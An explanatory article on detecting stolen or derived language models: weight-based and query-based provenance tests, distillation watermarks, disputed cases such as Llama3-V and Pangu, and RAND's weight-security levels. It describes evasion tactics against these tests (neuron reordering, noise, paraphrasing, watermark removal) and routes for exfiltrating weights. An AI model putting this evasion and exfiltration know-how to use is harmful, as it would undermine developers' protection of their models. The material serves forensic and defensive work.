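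Anyone who says Numbat contains generated numbers could prove it by publishing the seed, the software and a list of the matching blocks. They would also have to quantise the generated numbers before comparing them, since Numbat's files contain only rounded values. No one appears to have published such a demonstration. A single 4-bit value could easily match by chance because it has only 16 possibilities, but thousands of matches in a row could not be an accident.

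### Running the model

If the weights look trained, the investigator can measure how well the model predicts ordinary text. The usual score is the average of −log p per token, the same quantity that training minimises. Numbat's vocabulary has 131,072 tokens, so a model that gave them all equal probability would score log 131,072, or about 11.8. A good language model typically scores around 2 on ordinary prose.

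Fluent answers alone would not show that the repository contains a leaked Claude model. A forger could have repackaged a published model, or written loading code that secretly sends each prompt to the real Claude and displays its reply. The investigator can rule out secret forwarding by keeping the computer offline, but must compare the model with published ones to rule out repackaging.

Outsiders could not take this step with Numbat on November 1 because the file list on its page named only the first of the 772 files. burner22 told readers to be patient while the rest uploaded. By early December, neither Anthropic nor any independent examiner appears to have confirmed that the checkpoint was genuine. A hoax is the likelier explanation. The uploader's figures for a checkpoint of several terabytes were consistent with one another, but the uploader did not demonstrate what the model could do.

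### Why cosine similarity fails when someone reorders neurons

The simplest way to compare two models of the same shape is to put their corresponding weights into two long lists, a and b, and calculate the cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = Σ aᵢbᵢ / √(Σ aᵢ² × Σ bᵢ²).

Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly, so a model and its descendant score close to 1. Two independently trained models score close to 0, because their corresponding weights have the same sign about half the time.

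But a thief can reorder the neurons, the units within a layer, just as a developer can do to mark a copy. Suppose a layer has two neurons with input weights (3, 1) and (−1, 2). If a thief swaps the neurons along with their connections, the model writes the same text, but the list of weights changes from (3, 1, −1, 2) to (−1, 2, 3, 1). The cosine similarity between the two lists is only −0.13, so an investigator who relied on it would wrongly conclude that the model was not a copy.

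HuRef, a method that Boyi Zeng and colleagues published in 2024, compares combinations of weights that stay the same when someone reorders the neurons. For example, if one neuron has an input weight of 3 and an output weight of 2, and another has −1 and 4, the sum of their products is 3 × 2 + (−1) × 4 = 2, whichever neuron comes first.

The same idea works for attention, the part of the model that determines which earlier tokens matter for the current one. It uses two matrices, W_Q and W_K, and only their product, W_Q W_Kᵀ, affects the result. If a thief multiplies both by the same rotation matrix R, the product becomes W_Q R Rᵀ W_Kᵀ, which equals W_Q W_Kᵀ because R Rᵀ is the identity matrix.

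Reordering the model's entire hidden vector would still scramble the rows and columns of that product. HuRef therefore also multiplies by the embedding table E and compares

E W_Q W_Kᵀ Eᵀ.

This table has one row and one column for each token, so reordering the hidden vector does not change it. HuRef builds similar tables from the other attention matrices and from the layers that process each token separately. The investigator only needs to choose tokens that both models share.

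### Comparing what the layers compute

Invariants of this kind still depend on the individual weights, which long retraining or pruning (removing part of the network) can change greatly. REEF, another 2024 method, gives two models the same 200 questions and records the hidden vectors each produces. For each model, it makes a table of how similar the vectors are for every pair of questions, then compares the two tables. If both models produce similar vectors for questions 1 and 2 and a different one for question 3, their tables will agree even if their neurons are in a different order.

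The standard measure for this comparison, centred kernel alignment (CKA), can give unrelated models very high scores. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calculated it for two sets of 200 random vectors with 8,192 dimensions and got 0.976 out of 1. CKA compares two tables, each showing how similar the vectors in one set are to each other. In so many dimensions, random vectors are nearly perpendicular, so the large numbers in each table are almost all on the diagonal, where each vector is compared with itself. The two diagonals match, which produces a high score even though the sets are unrelated. A corrected version of the measure gave 0.001.

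The correction doesn't solve the whole problem. Seven separately trained models from well-known families still scored between 0.61 and 0.80 against one another. When Tang and colleagues kept the models' architectures but replaced their weights with random ones, the average score fell from 0.69 to 0.46. Training had evidently made the models more alike, probably because they had learned from similar text. Henry saw something similar in two of his small networks, trained on the same task from different seeds. They seemed to represent the task in unrelated directions, but after he rotated one set to fit the other, the overlap in early layers was 0.99.

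Tang and colleagues' own method, TrFP, measures how each layer changes the hidden vector as a text passes through the model. It records three numbers per layer for each of 200 secret texts. The first is the length of the layer's change divided by the length of the vector, so a change of length 2 to a vector of length 10 gives 0.2. The second is that ratio minus the previous layer's ratio, and the third is the vector's total distance from where it started. Reordering the neurons doesn't change any of these numbers. Because most models share broad patterns from layer to layer, TrFP subtracts the average over all the texts, then calculates the cosine similarity between the two models' remaining values.

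Tang and colleagues compared 14 source models with 56 candidates from the same seven families, and counted any score of at least 0.5 as a match. PCS compares weights directly by cosine similarity, and ICS uses invariants like HuRef's. CREF and AttnDiff are based on what happens inside the model as it reads a text.

| Method | Related pairs recognised | Unrelated pairs correctly rejected |
|---|---|---|
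| PCS | 91.7% | 100% |
| ICS | 93.9% | 100% |
| REEF | 100% | 0% |
| CREF | 100% | 2.1% |
| AttnDiff | 100% | 28.6% |
| TrFP | 100% | 100% |

REEF's zero is partly due to its threshold, which could be higher. But in a smaller test, no threshold would have separated all the related pairs from the unrelated ones, because Qwen3-1.7b scored 0.685 against the base version of Qwen2.5-7b and only 0.674 against its own instruction-trained version. The weight-based methods, by contrast, missed some descendants but never linked unrelated models.

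TrFP made no errors on 672 unrelated pairs, but these pairs come from only seven families, which make 21 different pairings. If each pairing counts as one observation, the actual false-positive rate could be as high as 13 per cent and still be consistent with this result. The method needs testing on many more families before anyone relies on it in court.

TrFP's robustness results are still promising. It scored close to 1 for all six models that other developers had made by further training Llama 2, including ones for programming, mathematics and Chinese. Its score also stayed stable on models pruned from 7 billion parameters to 2.7 or 1.3 billion, where direct cosine similarity fell almost to zero and the invariants scored below 0.58. Tang and colleagues report that it withstood quantisation, merging and an attacker who knew the method but not the secret texts and trained the model to lower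 its score.

According to *SeedPrints*, existing fingerprints become unreliable when a thief steals an early checkpoint and continues the main training, because they rely on features that appear only after substantial training. The *SeedPrints* method instead uses small biases in a model's predictions that come from its random starting weights and are present before training begins.

### Testing whether two models are independent

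An investigator can't tell from a similarity score alone how often unrelated models would score as highly. In 2025, Sally Zhu, Ahmed Ahmed, Rohith Kuditipudi and Percy Liang addressed this with a statistical test. Its null hypothesis, the assumption being tested, is that developers trained the two models separately from independent random starting weights.

The test works because the neurons in a layer are interchangeable before training. Standard training treats them alike, so it could just as easily have produced the same model with its neurons in any other order. If models A and B are independent, A's order should resemble B's no more than a random order would. If A descends from B, it has inherited B's order, and shuffling A's neurons will make the two models less alike.

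Suppose an investigator makes T shuffled copies of A and finds that k of them are at least as similar to B as the original is. The p-value is then

p = (k + 1) / (T + 1).

With 99 copies, none of which matches B as well as the original, p is 0.01. Getting p down to one in a billion this way would take a billion copies. Zhu and colleagues avoided making so many copies by pairing each neuron in one model with its closest counterpart in the other and calculating how unusual the resulting order is. The probability that seven neurons would all pair up in their original order by chance is 1 in 5,040. Real layers have thousands of neurons, so a genuine match can produce an extremely small p-value.

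The researchers applied their tests to all 210 pairs among 21 open-weight models and correctly identified every related pair. The p-values are valid whatever data the two developers used, so a developer can't credibly attribute a match to both models having learned from the same web pages.

A thief who shuffles the neurons defeats this version of the test, because the stolen model then looks like one of the investigator's shuffled copies. Zhu and colleagues designed a second test for layers in which each neuron has two sets of input weights, as in Llama. It pairs the two models' neurons twice, once with each set of weights, and checks whether the pairings agree. If a thief has moved neuron 5 to position 900, both pairings should match 5 with 900. For unrelated models, the two pairings should agree only by chance.

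The second test doesn't give exact p-values, though its results behaved like p-values in the experiments. It can also find copied parts. Zhu and colleagues used it to trace which parts of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 Meta had reused in the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. Miqu would be useful for checking any such method, since Mistral has confirmed that it made Miqu by retraining Llama 2.

### What a p-value means here

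A p-value of 0.001 means that independent models would give a result at least this extreme once in a thousand comparisons, not that the accused developer has a 0.1 per cent chance of being innocent. Suppose an investigator compares a suspect file with 2,000 unrelated models and treats any p-value below 0.001 as a match. On average, two will match by chance. To keep the chance of any false match below 0.1 per cent, the investigator has to divide the threshold by 2,000 and accept only p-values below 0.0000005.

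Even a tiny p-value rules out only independence between two models. Their common features may still have an innocent explanation, such as inheritance from a third model that both developers were allowed to use. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, note that open-weight models often go through many stages of modification and redistribution, so the common ancestor may be several steps back. The p-value also doesn't show who copied whom. Dated checkpoints and training records are better evidence of that.

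Developers could also, in principle, violate the null hypothesis by choosing the same seed. DePue recovered the same seed from DeepSeek-V3 and V4-Flash, and many programmers use the same few numbers. Two companies that used the same seed, software, chip and matrix sizes would start from identical weights, and their models could remain measurably alike after separate training. Competitors are unlikely to match on all four, and an investigator can rule this out by checking the training settings.

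### Likenesses with innocent explanations

Two models can have the same number of layers and the same matrix sizes because they share an architecture. Developers often copy published designs, which saves them from adapting the software that runs the model. But a shared architecture wouldn't make thousands of individual neurons match, because training from each developer's own random starting weights would have produced different neurons.

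Similar training data can explain why two models give similar answers, make the same factual errors and score high on comparisons of hidden vectors, but not why their individual weights match. Distillation, which trains a student model on a teacher model's answers, can't explain matching weights either. Comparing weights therefore would not link a student to its teacher, however many answers the student's developer had collected.

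A shared tokenizer is weaker evidence still, because many developers reuse a published one. The evidence is stronger if the tokenizer contains special tokens that a particular team invented for its own model. But even those tokens show only that someone copied the tokenizer, which is a small text file, not that they copied the weights.

### Llama3-V and MiniCPM

In May 2024, three students, two of them at Stanford, released Llama3-V, a model that answers questions about images. They said training it cost less than $500. Users soon noticed that it closely resembled MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, which researchers at Tsinghua University and the Chinese start-up ModelBest had published shortly before.

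Llama3-V and MiniCPM had almost the same code and configuration, apart from some renamed variables, and Llama3-V's tokenizer included special tokens that the MiniCPM team had added. The students who developed Llama3-V initially said they had only used MiniCPM's tokenizer. That could explain the tokens, but not why Llama3-V's weights ran in MiniCPM's program after someone renamed the weights.

The MiniCPM team then produced more specific evidence. It had taught its model to read ancient Chinese characters on bamboo strips, using unpublished images it had scanned and labelled itself. Llama3-V could read them too, and made many of the same mistakes. Public training data could not explain this ability. Distillation from MiniCPM might explain it, if the students had happened to ask MiniCPM about bamboo strips, but distillation wouldn't explain the interchangeable weights.

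The team also reported that Llama3-V behaved like MiniCPM with random noise added to its weights. Adding noise does little to hide a copy. For example, if the noise has a tenth of the standard deviation of the weights, the cosine similarity between the original and altered weights is still 1/√1.01, or about 0.995.

A simple test of the whole model could have misled an investigator here, because both teams openly said they had built on Meta's Llama 3. The language parts would match even if the students had done nothing wrong. A better test would compare only the layers that connect images to text, which the MiniCPM team had trained itself, or subtract Llama 3's weights from both models and compare what remains. Nobody needed such a test in the end, because two of the students apologised in June and withdrew the model.

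### Pangu and Qwen

The evidence was much weaker in a dispute over Pangu Pro MoE, a model that Huawei published at the end of June 2025. A few days later, an anonymous group calling itself HonestAGI claimed that Huawei had derived the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The group calculated the standard deviation of the weights in each layer's attention matrices, compared how it changed across the layers of the two models, and reported a correlation of 0.927.

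Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the claim on July 5. It said it had not built the model by further training another company's model, and that it had followed the licences of the open-source code it used. An anonymous writer who claimed to work on Pangu then alleged that colleagues had reused Qwen models, but nobody has publicly confirmed the writer's identity.

Critics of HonestAGI's statistic objected that unrelated models can also score highly on it. A standard deviation reduces millions of weights to one number, and these numbers often change smoothly from layer to layer. For example, if one four-layer model has standard deviations of 0.020, 0.022, 0.025 and 0.029, and another has 0.031, 0.034, 0.036 and 0.041, their correlation is 0.99 because both sets rise with depth. Two developers who use similar architectures and training settings could easily get similar curves without sharing any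 weights.

To show that 0.927 was unusual, HonestAGI would have needed to calculate the same correlation for many pairs of models known to be unrelated, preferably with the same number of layers and similar training settings. The share of those pairs scoring at least 0.927 would have given readers a usable p-value, which the correlation alone does not. Five pairs in a hundred would make the figure weak evidence, while none in ten thousand would make it a serious reason to investigate.

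The weights of both models are public, so anyone can apply a better test. Comparing HuRef's attention products would be a good start, because Huawei could not have hidden a copy from that test by reordering neurons alone. There appears to be no result yet that both sides accept. HonestAGI's correlation is too weak to support an accusation of copying, but that doesn't show that Huawei trained Pangu from scratch.

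## Testing a suspect model that can only be queried

Anyone can download Pangu and Qwen and compare their weights, but a company that runs a stolen model behind an API has no reason to hand over its files. An investigator has only the service's replies, perhaps with a few log-probabilities, which are too few for the signature check on a model's last layer. The replies can still help to show whether the service runs the developer's own model, a model made by altering its weights, or a model trained on its outputs.

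People often confuse these questions because the suspect's answers may resemble the original's in all three cases. A model distilled from Claude can write like Claude without containing any of its weights, and a copy of Claude can write quite differently after heavy fine-tuning.

| Suspicion | Test | What the investigator needs | What a positive result establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The service runs this very model | Compare many sampled answers from both | Text from the service and a trusted copy of the model | The answers are too alike for the test to separate. The operator may have the weights or may be forwarding requests |
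| Its model derives from these weights | Compare next-token agreement with that of unrelated models | Replies to 500 to 3,000 prompts, and good control models | The two models are unusually alike, perhaps because of similar training data |
| Its model derives from these weights | Look for the order of the original's training data | A record of that order, and probabilities or millions of short replies | The suspect depends on that particular training run |
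| Its developer trained it on these outputs | Look for traces of the original's output watermark | The watermark's secret key and about 10,000 replies | The suspect learned from watermarked text, whoever collected it |

### Names and identifiers

The easiest evidence to obtain is a name that the operator forgot to remove. In March 2026, Cursor, which makes a programming assistant, released a model called Composer 2. Users spotted references to Kimi in a model identifier, the label that the operator's software uses to select a model. Cursor then confirmed that it had built Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, according to eWEEK's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). The identification required no statistical test. No weights had leaked, because Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Cursor used Kimi K2.5 again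 for Composer 2.5.

Composer 2 would be a good model for trying out provenance tests, because Cursor has confirmed that it was built on a Moonshot model. Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice-president, told users that only about a quarter of the computing used to make the final model went into the base. Cursor's own training would then have used about three times as much computing as Moonshot's, far more than ordinary fine-tuning uses.

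An identifier comes from the operator's software, whereas the name a chatbot gives itself, such as Claude or ChatGPT, is only likely text generated by the model. The operator can change that name with one line of hidden instructions. Even without such instructions, the name is weak evidence, because people have posted vast numbers of chatbot answers on the web since ChatGPT appeared in 2022, and many of them mention OpenAI or ChatGPT. A developer who collects web pages for training will collect these answers too, without ever sending ChatGPT a request.

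DeepSeek-V3 often called itself ChatGPT when it came out in December 2024. American agencies later accused DeepSeek of distilling American models to train V3, but V3 could also have learned to call itself ChatGPT from ordinary web text.

A model that calls itself ChatGPT gives only weak evidence that it was distilled from ChatGPT. Suppose 60 per cent of models distilled from ChatGPT use the name, and so do 30 per cent of other models. An investigator who put the chance of distillation at 20 per cent before seeing the name should raise it to only 33 per cent afterwards. The absence of the name is also weak evidence of innocence, since a distiller can delete every training example that contains it.

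Similar style does not prove copying either, because a model can learn another's favourite phrases and frequent use of lists from web pages, or from a public set of example conversations that both developers used.

### Does the service run this very model?

Two copies of the same model rarely give identical answers, because a model usually picks each token at random according to its probabilities. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) therefore compares many answers at once. The investigator sends the same prompts, with the same settings, to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, and collects several answers to each prompt from both.

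The test counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token. Let a be the average share of matching positions for two answers from the trusted copy, b the share for two answers from the service, and c the share for one answer from each. The distance between the models is then

a + b − 2c.

If a is 10 per cent, b is 12 per cent and c is 9.5 per cent, the distance is 0.10 + 0.12 − 2 × 0.095 = 0.03. For two copies of the same model, the three averages should be about equal and the distance close to zero. To check whether 0.03 could be due to chance, the investigator repeatedly shuffles the answers between the two collections and recalculates the distance. If only 4 of 1,000 shuffles give a distance at least as large, the p-value is about 0.005.

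Gao and her colleagues tried this on five open models, using 25 prompts from Wikipedia and an average of ten answers per prompt. With a false-positive rate of 5 per cent, the test typically had a 77.4 per cent chance of detecting that a model had been quantised or watermarked. It rarely detected a change from 32-bit to 16-bit weights. It had a better than even chance of detecting fine-tuning after just 42 training steps, even when the training text was computer code and the test prompts were from Wikipedia. It almost always distinguished different models, though it sometimes missed a swap between two versions of Llama.

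They then tested 31 services from nine companies that claimed to offer Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven, including all four run by Perplexity, gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's published weights. The answers from Perplexity's version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 differed from Meta's about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did. Each set of prompts cost less than $1 to run on a service. The researchers could not establish why the services differed, but quantisation or a wrongly implemented sampling setting could be enough to explain it. Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, whose services passed every test, as the paper discloses. The code and data are public, so others can check the results.

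The test is better at catching a host that sells a different model from the one it advertises than at catching a thief. Quantising a stolen model or giving it hidden instructions changes its answers, so a detectable difference does not clear the operator of theft. Finding no difference doesn't prove that the models are identical either, because a test that catches 77 per cent of altered versions misses the rest.

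Even if the service uses the developer's model, its operator may not have the weights. A reseller could forward each request to the developer's API. Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude in this way. The developer can check for this by sending the suspect service a prompt containing a random phrase, then searching its own logs for the phrase. If the phrase appears, the developer can close the account that sent it, and the weights probably weren't stolen.

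A developer may also want to ask fewer questions so the operator doesn't notice the test. *DiFR* (2025) describes a later method, the Rank-based Uniformity Test, which needs only one answer per prompt from the service. The developer typically generates 100 answers to the same prompt on a trusted copy and uses that copy's probabilities to rank the service's answer among them. If the service runs the same model, every rank is equally likely, so about a tenth of its answers should fall in the top tenth. The method requires the trusted copy's logits, which the developer has.

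### Does its model derive from these weights?

Fine-tuning a stolen model changes its answers but usually leaves many patterns in its output intact. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, look for these patterns in the first token a model writes after an unfinished sentence. Good prompts have many plausible continuations. Almost any model will complete "To be or not to" with "be", but different models may continue "The harbour master unfolded the old" differently.

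The investigator calculates how often the suspect gives the same token as its supposed parent. This rate alone is weak evidence, because unrelated models also agree on many tokens. The investigator therefore measures the suspect's agreement with several control models that are definitely not its ancestors, and tests whether the suspect agrees more with the supposed parent than with any of them.

The researchers use the Holm–Bonferroni correction to allow for the number of comparisons. With ten controls and an overall error rate of 5 per cent, the smallest of the ten p-values must be below 0.05/10, the next below 0.05/9, and so on up to 0.05 for the largest. They identify a model as the parent only if all ten p-values are below their thresholds.

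Nikolić and colleagues assembled two collections of popular models from Hugging Face. In the table, precision is the share of the test's positive results that were correct, and recall is the share of real derivations that the test detected.

| | Models with 1 to 4 billion parameters | Models with under 1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Possible parents | 10 | 57 |
| Known parent–child pairs | 100 | 383 |
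| 500 prompts: precision, recall | 100%, 81% | 95%, 56% |
| 1,000 prompts: precision, recall | 99%, 86% | 94%, 68% |
| 2,000 prompts: precision, recall | 98%, 89% | 92%, 77% |
| Cases where the true parent agreed most | 93% | 89% |

With 3,000 prompts, precision was 90 to 95 per cent and recall was 80 to 90 per cent. Results were similar with only 500 prompts when they were chosen so that the possible parent models disagreed with one another.

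Precision falls as the investigator asks more questions because the test treats only the choice of prompts as random. Suppose the suspect agrees with one unrelated model on 53 per cent of prompts and with another on 50 per cent. With 300 prompts, the difference could easily be luck (p = 0.23). With 3,000, p is 0.01, so the difference is probably real, but it may exist because two developers used similar training text rather than because one model descends from the other.

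When the researchers named a suspected parent in advance, precision was close to 100 per cent, but they had chosen the false parents at random. In a real dispute, the accused model would probably resemble its supposed parent, since otherwise nobody would have accused it. All the larger children also had their true parent among the ten candidates, so we can learn little from that collection about how often the test would accuse a model whose parent was missing.

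The method assumes that the operator doesn't try to defeat it, for example by having a second model reword every reply. *Stemma* (2026) makes the same assumption. Its test suits a developer investigating a leak, because it builds its questions from the original model's logits but needs only text from the suspect.

### Screening 200 possible parents

Suppose an investigator compares a suspect with 200 possible parents and finds that it agrees with one of them on 62 per cent of next tokens. Unrelated control models agree with the suspect on 50 per cent on average, with a standard deviation of 3 points. The candidate is therefore

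(62 − 50) / 3 = 4

standard deviations above the average. If the scores of unrelated models follow a normal distribution, one such model has about a 0.00003 chance of scoring that high.

Multiplying this by 200, the number of candidates, gives a corrected p-value of about 0.006, so the match is still significant at the usual 5 per cent threshold.

The 0.006 figure also holds only if the investigator knows the average and standard deviation exactly. With only ten controls, both are rough estimates. Allowing for this with Student's t-distribution gives a corrected p-value of about 0.4, which is no evidence. With 57 controls, it is about 0.02.

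Badly chosen controls can also reverse the conclusion. Suppose the suspect and the candidate are both programming models, but the controls are general chatbots. The investigator replaces the controls with unrelated programming models, which agree with the suspect on 59 per cent of tokens on average, again with a standard deviation of 3 points. The candidate is now only one standard deviation above the average. About 32 of 200 unrelated programming models would score at least as high, so the investigator has no reason to think that the suspect derives from the candidate.

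The opposite mistake hides real copying. If some controls descend from the suspect's parent without the tester knowing, they may agree with the suspect on 61 per cent of tokens, and the true parent's 62 per cent will look ordinary.

When Nikolić and colleagues used only four randomly chosen controls, precision fell to 55 per cent for the larger models and below 10 per cent for the smaller ones, which included specialised medical and programming models.

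*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports a false match between two real models. The volunteer group EleutherAI had trained Pythia-1.4b in two independent runs, on two versions of the same text collection. The two models agreed on 79.8 per cent of tokens, while one of them agreed with its fine-tuned descendant on only 77.1 per cent. Ten controls from other families scored between 49 and 65 per cent. Against those controls, the agreement test wrongly linked the two independent models, with a p-value of about 0.00001.

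### Using the order of the training data

Kuditipudi and his colleagues proposed a test that works even when two models were trained on similar text. Developers usually shuffle their training examples, so two developers who use the same web pages will almost certainly train on them in different orders. A model also tends to predict the examples it saw late in training slightly better than the ones it saw early. If a suspect model predicts the later examples from a developer's training run better than the earlier ones, it must depend on that run in some way.

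For each training passage, the investigator calculates

log p(suspect) − log p(reference),

where the two p's are the probabilities that the suspect and an independent reference model give the passage. As in EverTracer, subtracting the reference allows for passages that any model would find easy to predict. The investigator then ranks the passages by this difference and calculates the correlation with their order in training. If five passages in training order have differences of 0.1, 0.3, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5, the rank correlation is 0.9.

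Real correlations are between about 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many passages. For unrelated models, the correlation varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√n, where n is the number of passages. A correlation of 0.01 is about 3 standard deviations from zero with 100,000 passages and 10 with a million.

Kuditipudi and colleagues tested 41 models that other people had made from Pythia and OLMo, open models with published training orders, using between 100,000 and 5 million passages of 64 tokens. The p-value was at most 1 in 100 million for all but six. The three weakest results for Pythia came from small models that predicted ordinary text much worse than their parents did, so the fine-tuning that let them escape detection had also damaged them. The test also revealed an apparent labelling mistake. The model pythia-2.8b-deduped, which researchers often use, matched the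 training order of the version trained on text with duplicates, with a p-value of about 10⁻⁶⁰.

The trace survived some later training. In one experiment, the researchers took a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia checkpoint from halfway through training and tested whether the finished model still showed the order in which the checkpoint had seen its training data. The p-value was about 10⁻⁶⁶.

The developer of a private model can use this test because it knows the order of its own data. It should keep a record of that order and deposit a hash of the record before releasing the model, as it would for planted questions. To convince outsiders without publishing everything, it could reveal the order of just one part, such as the Wikipedia articles.

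Few commercial APIs provide the probabilities that the test needs, but the researchers showed that text alone can be enough. They gave a 7-billion-parameter OLMo the first 16 tokens of each of 3 million passages and recorded whether the next token it generated matched the one in the passage. The resulting p-value was 0.00016, though the suspect was the original model, without fine-tuning.

A test with 8 million short passages would cost an estimated $179 at the May 2025 price of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, but it would require 56 million one-token replies. At ten requests a second, it would take 65 days, giving an operator plenty of time to notice.

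Sometimes an investigator can't query the unknown model and has only text it wrote, such as the posts of a suspicious social media account. One version of the test counts phrases that the text shares with each part of the training data. When the text came from the original Pythia model, the test needed 1.28 million tokens, more than an ordinary account posts, to bring the typical p-value down to 0.025.

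A second version needs far less text but more computing. The developer repeats the last part of the original model's training several times with the data in different orders, then checks whether the original assigns the suspect's text a higher probability than the retrained models do. With 640 tokens from a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, the typical p-value was 0.0014, but a quarter of the trials gave 0.06 or more. In experiments on tiny models, fine-tuning the original on an extra 1 per cent of data was enough to make the test lose its power.

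These results mean that a model's text carries faint traces of the order in which the model learned. A student trained on enough of that text might pick up the same traces, so a positive result doesn't rule out distillation. The experiments on derived models did not test this. A very strong correlation would be more likely in a model that inherited the weights than in a distilled one.

### Did someone train it on the model's outputs?

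A developer can prepare for distillation by watermarking its model's text. In a common design, before writing each token, the server uses a secret key and the previous two tokens to choose a quarter of the vocabulary as "green". It then adds 3 to the logit of every green token, which would raise their combined probability from 25 per cent to 87 per cent. The green list changes with each pair of preceding tokens, so readers don't notice a pattern.

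Someone with the key can count the green tokens in a text. A hundred tokens of ordinary text should contain about 25. The probability of finding 50 or more by chance is about 1 in 15 million.

This watermark does not help find stolen weights, because the server adds it while choosing tokens, and a thief who runs the weights on other hardware will leave that step out. A student model, however, learns from text that already contains the pattern.

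Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) showed in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* that a watermark leaves a detectable trace in a student model trained on the watermarked text. They used a watermarked version of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 to write 100,000 instructions with answers. They then trained the original LLaMA of the same size on mixtures containing 0 to 100 per cent watermarked examples.

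The trace is too weak to see in a single answer. Suppose a student chooses green tokens 26 per cent of the time instead of 25. In 100 tokens, that adds one green token, but chance alone typically adds or removes about four. In 600,000 tokens, it adds 6,000, about 18 times the standard deviation. Sander and colleagues scored that many tokens from a student they could only query, using roughly 10,000 queries.

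The share of the student's training data that must be watermarked depends on what the investigator has. The table gives the shares at which the p-value was below 1 in 100,000.

| Access to the student | Teacher kept the answers it sent the distiller | Teacher did not keep them |
|---|---|---|
| Weights or logits | 1% | 5% |
| Text only | 1% | About 10% |

Saved answers help because the investigator can ask the student the same questions it was trained on, but only if the developer knows which accounts the distiller used. Otherwise, the investigator has to guess what the distiller asked. When the researchers trained a student on English text and tested it in other languages, the trace was much weaker.

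Scoring can produce a false positive when the investigator's prompts contain watermarked text, because any model may repeat phrases that carry the watermark. In one set of tests, this gave average p-values below 10⁻³⁰ for a student model that had never trained on watermarked text. The false positives disappeared when Sander and colleagues scored each combination of tokens only once and ignored those that also appeared in the prompt.

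A distiller can weaken or remove the trace. When the researchers further trained a student on human-written text, the p-value rose from about 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸, which is still strong evidence. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) reported that a student can lose a learned watermark after fine-tuning on normal text. In 2025, Leyi Pan and colleagues completely removed inherited watermarks, either by paraphrasing the teacher's answers before training or by correcting the student's token choices during generation. A negative result is therefore weak evidence that no distillation took place.

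A distiller who uses the teacher only to grade answers avoids this watermark, because it collects almost no text. *Radioactive Feedback* (2026) describes a way to mark the grades instead. The teacher's scores slightly favour answers with a secret pattern in their form or in the way they solve the problem, so training the student to score well also teaches it the pattern. The mark remained detectable after further training, though attempts to remove it weakened it. It could help to trace the kind of grading that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek, but honest customers who use the model as a grader would also receive slightly biased scores.

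*Radioactive Feedback* also cites Anthropic's August 2026 post *How Claude's text watermark works*. If Claude's answers carry a suitable watermark, Anthropic could look for traces of it in models that other companies train from then on, but not in models that learned from Claude's earlier answers.

A trace in a student shows that watermarked text was in its training data, but not how the text got there. The student's developer may have queried the teacher through false accounts, bought other people's conversations or collected the answers from public web pages. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* found that a model can learn to imitate another's watermark, so a third party could also plant the evidence by publishing large amounts of text with the imitated watermark for others to train on. To accuse a particular company of taking the answers, the teacher's developer still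 needs account records that link the company to the requests.

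## Protecting weights and responding to a leak

A test can show that a suspect model derives from a private one, but it can't undo the leak. Developers therefore get most of their protection from controls that block theft of the weights or slow it enough to be noticed. After a leak, a quick response can still limit how far the copy spreads and preserve evidence for a legal claim.

### Attack routes and security levels

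*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) is the most detailed public guide to these controls. It draws on interviews with 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at leading AI companies, and lists 38 ways someone could obtain weights, from exploiting unpatched software to extortion and the military takeover of a data centre. Some are inexpensive, such as using a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a computer.

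The experts scored how feasible each route was for five classes of attacker. They judged eight routes probably infeasible for amateurs, professional hackers and criminal groups, but feasible for states. A company that planned only for criminals would have no reason to defend against those eight. The scores are rough averages of opinion, and the experts agreed less about states than about weaker attackers.

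Each of RAND's five security levels corresponds to one class of attacker and includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Access lists and logs, two-step login |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights kept only on servers, monitoring of copies, outside penetration tests |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Restricted ways to use the weights, approval by two people, dedicated machines |
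| 4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | Output limits built into hardware, confidential computing |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network |

RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve level 5. Its experts also disagreed about what the top two levels require. Some thought the level 3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The levels are useful for planning, but a developer that meets every item on the level 4 list could still lose its weights to a state.

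### Limiting what can leave a machine

Because model weights are large, a limit on outgoing data can make them very slow to copy. In one of RAND's examples, researchers can upload any program to the server that holds the weights, but the server returns at most 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, a one-terabyte model would take about 285 years to copy. The limit applies to everyone, so it works against both intruders and insiders.

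A limit of 400 kilobytes an hour will rarely affect a researcher who wants only text, since that is more than anyone can read in the time. But it would severely restrict someone studying the model's hidden vectors. In a model with a width of 8,192, one vector takes up 16 kilobytes at 16 bits per number, so the researcher could download only 24 vectors an hour. They would have to do the analysis on the server and download a summary.

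RAND also suggests giving up to 50 researchers a quota of one gigabyte a month each. One person would need 83 years to copy a terabyte, but 50 people working together, or an intruder with all 50 accounts, would need 20 months. RAND warns that a thief might take just 4 bits of each weight, and that a quarter of some models could be enough to provide dangerous capabilities. If the terabyte consists of 16-bit weights, 4 bits of each weight in a quarter of the model come to about 63 gigabytes, which 50 accounts could copy in five or six weeks. The developer therefore also needs a low cap on the total copied from all accounts.

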